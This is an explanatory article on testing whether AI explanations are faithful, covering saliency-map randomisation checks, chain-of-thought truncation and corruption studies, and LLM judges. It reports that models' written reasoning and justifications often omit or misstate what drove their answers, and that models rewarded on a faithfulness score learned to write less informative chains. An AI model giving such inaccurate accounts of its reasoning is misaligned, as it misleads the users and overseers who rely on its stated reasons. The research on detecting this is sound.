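# Testing AI explanations by destroying their supposed cause

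## How the test works and what a result shows

An explanation of an AI system's output is any account of why the system produced it, such as a heat map laid over a photograph, a paragraph of reasoning, a lender's stated reasons for refusing a loan, or a claim that a few parts of a neural network do a certain job. Each account names a cause. In a perturbation test, a researcher destroys, removes or replaces that supposed cause and measures whether the explanation, or the output it explains, changes as the explanation implies.

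Many explanations now come from language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. When asked why it gave an answer, a model will write a fluent reply, but that reply may not describe what produced the answer.

### Why a convincing explanation can be false

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it identifies what produced the output. Their simplest case of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator added to a classifier. Its designers train it on explanations that people wrote, so it learns to write similar ones, but nothing in the training ties its sentences to the classifier's decisions.

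A language model explaining itself is in a similar position. It learns from human writing, and developers then tune it on human ratings of its replies. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that this tuning could work against faithful self-explanation. Raters can reward an explanation for sounding right, but they cannot see whether it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg want human opinion kept out of faithfulness testing for the same reason, since people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it.

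An explanation can help users without showing how the model reached its answer. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided.

The difference matters most when someone acts on the reasons. A US lender that rejects an applicant must list its "principal reasons". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) interpret the rules as requiring reasons that reflect the real basis of the model's decision. An applicant given a plausible but unfaithful list would try to fix the wrong thing.

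Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. Researchers also cannot observe the model's reasoning directly to compare it with the explanation, so they rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Perturbation tests are one such proxy, and they come in four main forms.

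### Four forms of the test

To randomise the model, the researcher replaces its weights, the numbers that training sets, with random ones, or retrains it on shuffled labels, and then produces the explanation again by the same method. This tests whether the explanation depends on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made the test well known by showing that some image heat maps barely changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea much more widely. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found "significant" responses to human emotions. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier read the internal activity of a language network with random weights and could still predict, better than a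 trivial baseline, whether a film review was positive. Anyone reporting such a result for a trained network therefore also needs the result for the same network with random weights.

**Editing the input.** Here the researcher removes or swaps the evidence that the explanation points to. For highlighted words there are two standard measures. Write s(x) for the probability the model gives its answer on input x, and R for the highlighted words:

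- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where a large drop counts in the explanation's favour;
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), where a small drop does.

Comprehensiveness tests whether the model needs the highlighted words, while sufficiency tests whether those words are enough for it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", and either word alone would produce a negative verdict. Highlighting only "dreadful" gives an excellent sufficiency score and a comprehensiveness score near zero. Removing a feature also means replacing it with something. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list zeros, the population average, another sample and a blurred image among the usual replacements, and show that the importance assigned to a feature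 depends on which one is used.

Written explanations don't highlight a region of the input that can be destroyed, so the researcher adds or swaps a cue instead. A cue is information that should not decide the answer, such as a hint or an author label. If the answer changes and the explanation does not mention the cue, the explanation fails. The test checks whether the explanation names something known to have influenced the answer.

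**Corrupting the written reasoning.** A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes four standard ways to alter it: cutting it short, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue, replacing the text with dots, or paraphrasing it. If the answer depends on the content of the reasoning, the first three should tend to change the answer and a paraphrase should not. Reasoning can be coherent without influencing the answer. In *RFEval* (2026), models' reasoning agreed with their answers at a consistently high rate without intervention, but under intervention Qwen3-32B scored 73 percent for faithfulness and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 56 percent.

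This form of the test only makes sense for text that comes before the output. It suits a generative reward model, which writes a rationale and then scores an answer. Developers then use the scores to train another model. The test also suits some LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare other models' answers, usually with a written justification. But if a judge writes its justification after the verdict, corrupting the justification cannot change the verdict, even if the justification is honest.

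A language model is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information between words, and neurons. Researchers explain a behaviour by naming a circuit or a feature. A circuit is a small set of components said to carry out the behaviour. A feature is one of the many signals that a tool called a sparse autoencoder separates from the network's activity. Ablating a component means switching it off by replacing its activity with zero, an average, or its value on another input.

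Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of the input "The manager", after which a model should prefer "is" to "are". The researcher records a component's activity on "The managers", copies it into the run on "The manager", and measures how far the preference shifts towards "are". This tests whether the component contributes to the model's choice of verb.

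### A worked example

In an invented example, an LLM judge compares 100 pairs of answers, and the prompt labels one answer in each pair "written by an expert" and the other "written by a student". A researcher swaps the labels without changing the answers and asks again. The judge now prefers the other answer in 30 of the 100 pairs. It mentions the label in 2 of its justifications for those 30 verdicts.

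The researcher can't conclude that the label decides 30 percent of verdicts, because 8 of 100 also flip in a null control, which repeats the procedure with the prompts unchanged, leaving out the disturbance that should matter. That rate is plausible. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) re-ran four judges on identical inputs at the setting meant to make output repeatable, and between 0.13 and 9.7 percent of verdicts still flipped.

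The estimated effect of the swap is therefore 22 points, not 30. If the two sets of runs count as independent samples, the 95 percent interval is roughly 12 to 32 points, well above zero. The finding about the justifications changes little. Even if all 8 chance flips were among the 28 cases where the justification did not cite the label as a reason, the label would still account for about 20 of those cases. If the re-run had flipped 28 verdicts instead of 8, the estimated effect of the label would be almost zero, and leaving it out of the justifications would not be a fault.

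Re-running is a weak control, however, because swapping a label also changes the prompt's wording, and wording affects models' answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9 percent of answers flipped. Paraphrasing one sentence instead flipped 14.1 percent. In a separate triage experiment, the effect of an edit exceeded the noise from re-running in 14 combinations of edit, task and model, but in 12 of those it disappeared when the edit was compared with a paraphrase instead. The paraphrase also has to change about as much text as the edit does, because the amount of rewording can affect the flip rate. On one triage question, flips rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of reworded text rose from 5 to 60 percent. The researcher with the 100 pairs should therefore make an equally small edit to the label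 line that doesn't change its meaning. If that flipped 27 verdicts, the 22 points would mostly reflect sensitivity to wording.

A positive control checks that the test can detect an effect when there is one. Yang and colleagues made the same gender swap but asked "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87 percent of answers in the smaller of two models and 96 percent in the larger. A null result on the medical questions is therefore some evidence that gender did not affect those answers.

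The score also depends on which cases are counted. Under the rule in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a case fails only when the answer flips and the explanation omits the change, and the score averages over every case. The invented judge then scores 1 − 28/100 = 0.72. Counting only the flipped cases gives 2/30, or 0.07. A judge that flipped three of the 100 verdicts and never mentioned the label would score 0.97 under the paper's rule.

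If the wording control comes out low, the researcher may conclude that the label influences this judge on pairs like these, and that the judge's justifications mostly do not mention this influence. The researcher cannot tell from the numbers which of the flipped verdicts the label caused, or conclude that the merits cited in the justifications played no part. The label may also have shifted the judge's leaning in the 70 unflipped cases without changing the verdict.

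### What a pass shows

An explanation passes if the predicted change occurs and is larger than in a matched control. Passing shows dependence, but the explanation may still be wrong or incomplete. A heat map may change when the model's weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels, and a chain of thought may influence the answer but omit a hint that also influenced it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the limit of what ablation shows, using the example of refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests. If changing the activity at some layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim only that effect, under the conditions tested. Claiming to have found the refusal mechanism goes further, as does predicting what will happen with new attempts to get round it.

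A model with no content can pass some tests. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where a standard requirement is that a simplified model predict its own future. A model that maps every state to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A test that rejects empty candidates can still accept explanations that lack independent support. The same paper labelled sparse-autoencoder features by the words they respond to most, using a criterion that rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features. Ablation then supported the label for 45 percent of the accepted features, compared with 0.5 percent of matched controls. The labels carried real information, but more than half had no independent support.

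The control can also be too weak. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) searched models' internal activity for the trace of a planted cue. In one model, editing the direction fitted to the cue had a clearly larger effect than editing a random direction of matching geometry. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of the apparent trace came from the fitting procedure.

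### What a failure shows

The obvious reading of a failure is that the explanation is unfaithful. There are two others.

Removing a component may change nothing even if the component is a cause, because the cause may be redundant. In an example Mueller borrows from a philosopher, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. The bottle would still break without Suzy's rock, but it would be odd to say her rock did nothing. Networks contain a good deal of redundancy, and other components sometimes compensate for an ablated one. Mueller suggests removing components in groups, and switching a component on where it is normally quiet as well as off where it is active.

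A test may also find little effect because the disturbance, or the measure of its effect, was too weak. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies, the rate at which one model switched between "professor" and "nurse" was only 0.7 points higher than in the paraphrase control. But a swap to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, a systematic bias that rarely changed the model's answer.

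When a test of internal causes fails, Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the cause is "not established" for that intervention, at that place and strength. But I think it would be too generous to excuse every silent explanation in the same way.

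## Saliency maps: where the test began

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a classifier's output, and displays the scores as a heat map. If the classifier labels a photograph "bird", the map should be bright on the pixels that led to that label. Nobody has a correct map to check it against, so people often judged saliency methods by how sensible their maps looked.

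### From a gradient to a map

The simplest method computes a gradient, which measures how fast the score for a class would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two inputs and two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Increasing x₁ by a small amount changes the output by w₁ times that amount, and the same holds for x₂ and w₂, so the gradient is (w₁, w₂). In this model, the explanation is the weights, so it changes whenever they do.

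Several other methods multiply the gradient by the input, which turns the map into (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). For an input of (5, 0) and weights of (2, 3), the gradient is (2, 3) and the product is (10, 0). Replacing the weights with random ones, say (−1, 4), changes the gradient to (−1, 4) and the product to (−5, 0). The first score changes sign, but the second stays zero because that pixel is black. A picture that showed only the size of the scores would look much the same. Integrated gradients, a popular method, also has this property because it averages the gradient along a path from a blank reference image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images.

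Many image networks use neurons that output zero when their total input is negative. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works backwards through these neurons, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer, a late stage that still keeps a rough layout of the image, and produces a coarse blob. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that blob by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

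### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested these methods on Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They randomised the weights in several ways. Full randomisation replaces every weight. Cascading randomisation starts at the output and works down towards the image, with a new map made after each step, and it took 17 steps for Inception v3. Layer-by-layer randomisation gives one layer random weights while the others keep their trained weights, which helps to identify the layers a map depends on.

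The label test used the same kind of network, trained on shuffled labels until it matched more than 95 percent of its training images to those labels. It could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same saliency maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, those maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

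The researchers compared maps using rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. They computed it once with the signs of the scores and once without. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions. To check these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

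| Method | What happened when the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed: pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed: pass |
| Guided backpropagation | No visible dependence on the weights: fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No visible dependence on the weights: fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs changed, outline stayed: depends on the measure |

One of the failures involved a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation gave nearly indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for a copy whose weights were all random, so the map could not have helped an engineer find a fault in the trained network.

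Integrated gradients was harder to judge. Its maps still showed the shape of a bird after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The label test gave similar results. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of a digit as positive evidence even when the network had learned only shuffled labels.

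### Why an edge detector looks right

An edge detector marks where an image's brightness changes sharply. It uses no classifier and no training data, but its output closely resembles some saliency maps.

Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen with a very small network. It slides one 3×3 filter w over a greyscale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

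Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 at positions where the neuron is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine nearby neurons are active. Across an even patch of sky the pattern is the same at every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. A random filter has this effect as well as a trained one. The calculation covers a single layer, and Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that deeper networks behave in the same way.

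A saliency map that highlights a bird's beak and wings cannot show that the network recognised the bird by them, because the same outline would appear for a network that had never seen a bird. People easily conclude otherwise because they expect the evidence to be in the outlines.

### Signs, black pixels and text

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop version of the paper, reported that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. Before the full paper appeared, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) published the first objection, a note that traced the result for integrated gradients on MNIST to how the comparison treated the scores.

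Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives those pixels a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two random maps correlate at more than 0.8 once half of their pixels are zero in both. When the signs of the scores were ignored and every pixel was counted, maps from trained and random networks correlated at nearly 1.0. Leaving out the black pixels reduced that to about 0.4, roughly the result of multiplying the digit by random numbers. Counting every pixel but keeping the signs reduced it to 0.0.

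In response, the full paper reported both signed and unsigned correlations, so its results for integrated gradients are mixed. Sundararajan and Taly argued only that this evidence did not show saliency methods to be untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy. Their reply did not strengthen the case for guided backpropagation.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the resemblance between maps before and after randomisation comes from multiplying by the input. Without the multiplication, the SSIM between integrated-gradients maps fell by almost half. When they ran the test on a language model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the maps changed with or without the multiplication. A model represents each word by many numbers, and the positive and negative scores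 of those numbers can cancel when added up. The same method can therefore appear sensitive to randomisation on text but not on photographs.

### The task can decide the verdict

Because an MNIST image contains only a digit, a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may also respond mostly to it. The two maps would then match even if the method described both networks correctly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises this objection. The task is a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

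They designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random network would not be expected to single out. In one, they removed the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to identify the incomplete images. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to identify the addition and a second to identify the digit, each to 99 percent accuracy. For the hardest task, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 percent accuracy.

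Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Plain gradients also passed.

That refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. But on ordinary photographs with one object in the middle, the method's maps may still fail to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld also compared only two methods, mainly by showing example maps. They accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but think this requirement may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they compared met it.

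Test results depend on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran four saliency methods on three systems that locate objects in photographs. They scored the maps by eye on features such as edges and texture, using 15 detections. All four methods scored 7 on one detector and 5 on another. On the third, Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5. Part of the reason is that the best-scoring detector has none of the neurons at which guided backpropagation discards negative gradients, so on that detector the method is the same as the plain gradient.

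### What top-down randomisation leaves intact

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) started from a contradiction between two tests. In each of the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, the researchers blurred the 30 regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation does badly on the weight-randomisation test, but on this blurring test it clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution.

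They give two reasons for the disagreement, and one is the scoring. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor close to zero and suggests that the explanation responded strongly to the model. Pure noise therefore gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks often look like noise, so some of their success in 2018 may have come from being noisy.

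The other reason is that the randomised network still works in part like the original. Cascading randomisation begins at the output, so the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the procedure. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of equal size, then by the formula of Binder and colleagues, the less active group has at most about a 3 percent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the more active one after the weights above become random.

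Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activity past a block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised part of a late block in one such network, ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated strongly with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have changed little. The explanation they tested did change little, but under the test this would count against it.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test produces unnatural images and that its results depend on what replaces the removed region. A plain edge detector might also do well on it, because blurring an object's outline would hurt most classifiers' performance. Guided backpropagation's good score is therefore weak evidence that its maps reflect one particular network. The argument about scoring is stronger, because it holds whichever method is right. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation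 test can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods by how much they respond.

### The revised tests and current use

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tried to repair both faults. The first revision averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises from the bottom layer up. This worsened the results of gradient methods most, as expected from the objection about noise. The effect was modest, with the largest SSIM gap between methods shrinking from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

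Their second revision drops the comparison between maps. It computes the entropy ξ of a map's scores, a measure of how spread out and disordered they are, and reports the relative increase after full randomisation:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

A random network should give a less orderly map, so a larger increase in disorder counts in a method's favour. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 order. But in some settings three established methods, including Grad-CAM, ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results stayed the same under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across settings, and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74.

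Binder and colleagues recommend a yes-or-no version of the test, which a method passes if its explanations change at all when the model's weights are randomized. Every method they examined passed. This version can still catch a method that ignores the model completely, but it can't help anyone choose among the methods that pass.

Researchers now mostly treat the check as necessary but not sufficient. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it as a standard metric for any kind of explanation that has a suitable measure of similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the check's known shortcomings and uses it only as a complementary diagnostic for a new saliency method. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes along which a method assigns credit inside the network under trained and randomised weights. The routes differed measurably even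 where the heat maps looked alike, so a method's calculation can depend on the model in ways the finished map doesn't show.

Passing the test also doesn't show which explanation to believe, because two methods can both depend on the model's weights and still disagree about which features mattered. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six saliency and related methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

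### Lessons for other explanations

Researchers have since applied weight randomisation to circuits and feature labels, where the difficulties found with heat maps can also arise. One difficulty is that the result can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared an image model's maps before and after full randomisation. The rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of each map overlapped by 0.109, close to the roughly 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the maps had failed the test. Smooth maps can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places. Counting shared words could similarly mislead a researcher comparing two written rationales, since two texts about the same question will share many.

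Good controls make such numbers easier to interpret. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) tested explanations of a weather-forecasting network by comparing maps from the trained network with maps from five randomised copies. As controls, it compared the random copies' maps with one another to measure how similar two maps are when neither network has learned anything, and compared the maps with the weather data to measure how much of each map repeats the input. Written explanations need the comparison with the input as much as heat maps do, because a model can produce a sensible-sounding reason just by restating the question.

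The researcher should also check how the disturbance affected the model. If the output barely changed, as in ResNet-34, an explanation that barely changed may be correct. The test cases should also distinguish a faithful explanation from one that would sound right for any model, as the espresso and the baboon did. For an LLM judge, the researcher could use pairs in which the longer, more polished answer is wrong, so that the judge could not plausibly explain a correct verdict by praising the chosen answer's clarity and detail.

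## Removing and corrupting steps in a chain of thought

A language model generates its chain of thought first and uses it as input when generating the answer, so a researcher can edit the chain and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the chain contains, the written reasoning probably did not produce it.

### The four tests of 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of edits that many later studies reuse. The researchers tested an assistant model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning before each answer.

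Two of the tests address the worry that the reasoning might be post hoc, written when the answer was already settled. In early answering, the researchers cut the chain after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. In the other test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30 percent of "Huhulians" own a TV, 24 percent of those owners own at least four TVs, and the model has to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It correctly answered 7.2 percent. When the 24 in its reasoning was changed to 20, it calculated 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent, so its answer had depended on the reasoning.

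Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a longer text helps by letting the model do more computation, regardless of the text's content. They replaced the chain with rows of dots, and accuracy did not rise above the level without a chain. To test whether the wording carries information that human readers can't see, they had a model that had not seen the question paraphrase the beginning of the chain. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks. They did not paraphrase the end because it nearly always contains the answer.

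Researchers now often use the dots to test for post-hoc reasoning, whereas the 2023 version tested for hidden computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

Lanham and colleagues scored each task by plotting how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the chain remained, then measuring the area above the curve. A score of 0 means truncation never changed the answer. Algebra word problems scored 0.44 and logic questions 0.26, but easy school science scored 0.02. Planting mistakes in the chain instead of truncating it gave somewhat higher scores and almost the same ranking of tasks. Removing the whole chain changed more than 60 percent of the algebra answers and fewer than 10 percent of the answers on the three lowest-scoring tasks.

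These scores did not track how much the chain improved accuracy. The chain added only 1 point on the logic questions. It lowered accuracy by almost 5 points on a sentence-completion task, yet truncating it changed answers there more often than on four tasks where it helped.

Larger models relied on the chain less. On seven of the eight tasks, removing the chain changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the chain mattered less when the model was larger or the sum was easier. This is probably because a model that can answer unaided has little need for its written reasoning. The reasoning can still be true, and Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can also be faithful.

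### Measuring a fall in probability

Counting changed answers misses cases where the model becomes less sure but gives the same answer. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, therefore turned early answering into a score based on probabilities. For a question q, reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ and the model's original answer a,

truncation faithfulness of step i = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

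The score for step i is the drop in the original answer's log-probability when step i and all later steps are removed. A score of s means the answer has become eˢ times less likely.

Suppose a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model writes "16 − 3 − 4 = 9", then "9 × 2 = 18", then "So she makes $18". With invented probabilities, the scores are:

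| Steps kept | Probability of "18" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.96 | – |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.94 | 0.02 (step 3) |
| Step 1 | 0.60 | 0.47 (step 2) |
| None | 0.12 | 2.08 (step 1) |

The last sentence adds almost nothing. Removing the multiplication as well still leaves 18 as the most likely answer, so a count of changed answers would show no effect, but the score shows one. Step 1's score of 2.08 covers the whole chain, so its own contribution is 2.08 − 0.47 = 1.61, which means it made the answer five times more likely.

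Swaroop and colleagues reported scores for a version of Qwen3-8B trained only to answer accurately. The average was 3.47 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which is equivalent to making the answer about 32 times less likely. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average was 0.15, or about 1.2 times less likely. One StrategyQA question asks whether playing happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, would be unusual at a funeral, and the prompt already explains that funerals are somber and seldom involve dancing. A smaller Qwen model wrote four reasoning steps for this question, and replacing any of them had no effect.

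The score depends on the kind of edit as much as on the task. When Swaroop and colleagues replaced a single step with an irrelevant fact, Qwen3-8B scored 0.58 on GSM8K if the model rewrote the later steps and 0.43 if they were left unchanged. Truncation produces a much higher score, partly because it removes information. *CRoS* (2026) makes this criticism and reports that models rewarded for high truncation scores learned to write shorter, less informative chains.

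### Harder tasks make the chain matter more

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied difficulty directly. They took chains that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. A model forced to continue this way is less likely to work out the answer again from the question than one that is shown the edited chain and asked for the answer in a new turn.

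The table shows how often the continuation ended in a wrong answer. MMLU is a collection of exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Without corruption, Gemma's accuracy was 87, 75 and 58 percent on the three sets, so the error spread more where the model was weaker. The comparison was flawed because the planted errors were wrong numbers in GSM8K and wrong arguments in the other sets. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. Wrong arguments spread in only 6.5 percent of GSM8K cases, while wrong numbers spread in 64.5 percent on a harder arithmetic task. Making the numerical error larger changed little. Within MMLU, where all questions have the same format,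 the rate ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology to 53.7 percent for global facts.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Two people checked 500 continuations by hand. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, they found the error had spread in 24 percent of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44 percent under the study's automatic labels. They found 15 percent for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

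When the error did not spread, the model had either corrected it openly or ignored it. The results don't reliably show which was more common, because the share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions to the LLM judge.

A model that recovers from a corrupted step may still have used the correct version in its original reasoning. The test shows how much the text constrains what the model writes next, not whether the original text described the model's computation. Corrupting a step is therefore a more informative test of faithfulness when the error spreads than when the model recovers.

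### Inserting a wrong argument

*RFEval* inserts a whole flawed argument instead of a single bad step. For each of its 7,186 questions, OpenAI's o3 model wrote plausible reasoning for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this text at the start of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue. They tested twelve open reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. They counted only cases where the inserted argument opposed the conclusion the model had reached without it.

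An output counts as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- without the insertion, the reasoning and answer support the same conclusion;
- with the insertion, they still do, or the model identifies what was wrong when it changes direction;
- the insertion changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer.

By this definition, 49.7 percent of outputs were unfaithful, and most of those violated the second condition. In a silent correction, for example, the model reaches the right answer without saying where it abandoned the flawed argument. In the gpt-oss models, the break in reasoning tended to come immediately after the insertion, while in the Qwen and DeepSeek models it more often came between the new reasoning and the final explanation or answer.

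Code scored 24 percent and maths 28 percent, compared with 70 percent for legal questions. Lanham and colleagues had found that maths answers depended most on the chain, but the two studies measured different things. Models have to fix a wrong step in a calculation for the calculation to work, and they often do so without comment, whereas legal questions leave more room to defend either side.

The score did not consistently increase with model size. It rose from 42 percent for Qwen3-8B to 73 percent for Qwen3-32B, but fell from 32 percent for gpt-oss-20b to 27.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with faithfulness (0.09) after the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks.

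Under the third condition, as the formula is written, a model fails if it openly rejects the inserted argument and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. A high score therefore requires a model to let a bad argument sway it, and low scores may partly reflect good error-checking.

### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a simpler edit, which works on commercial models whose weights are private. They split each chain into sentences and asked for the answer again with one sentence missing, and then with only one sentence present. This gives two measures:

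- necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer;
- sufficiency is the share of steps that produce the same answer on their own.

Their combined score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). A six-step chain with two necessary steps and one sufficient step scores 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28. They tested sixteen models on up to six tasks, including judging whether film reviews were positive and solving GSM8K problems. The table gives necessity first and sufficiency second.

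| Model | Film reviews | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88% / 2% | 88% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% / 44% | 91% / 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37% / 61% | 28% / 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% / 91% | 5% / 89% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1% / 97% | 16% / 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% / 98% | 9% / 80% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini and the DeepSeek models reason through their steps, while most other models write reasoning that is largely decorative.

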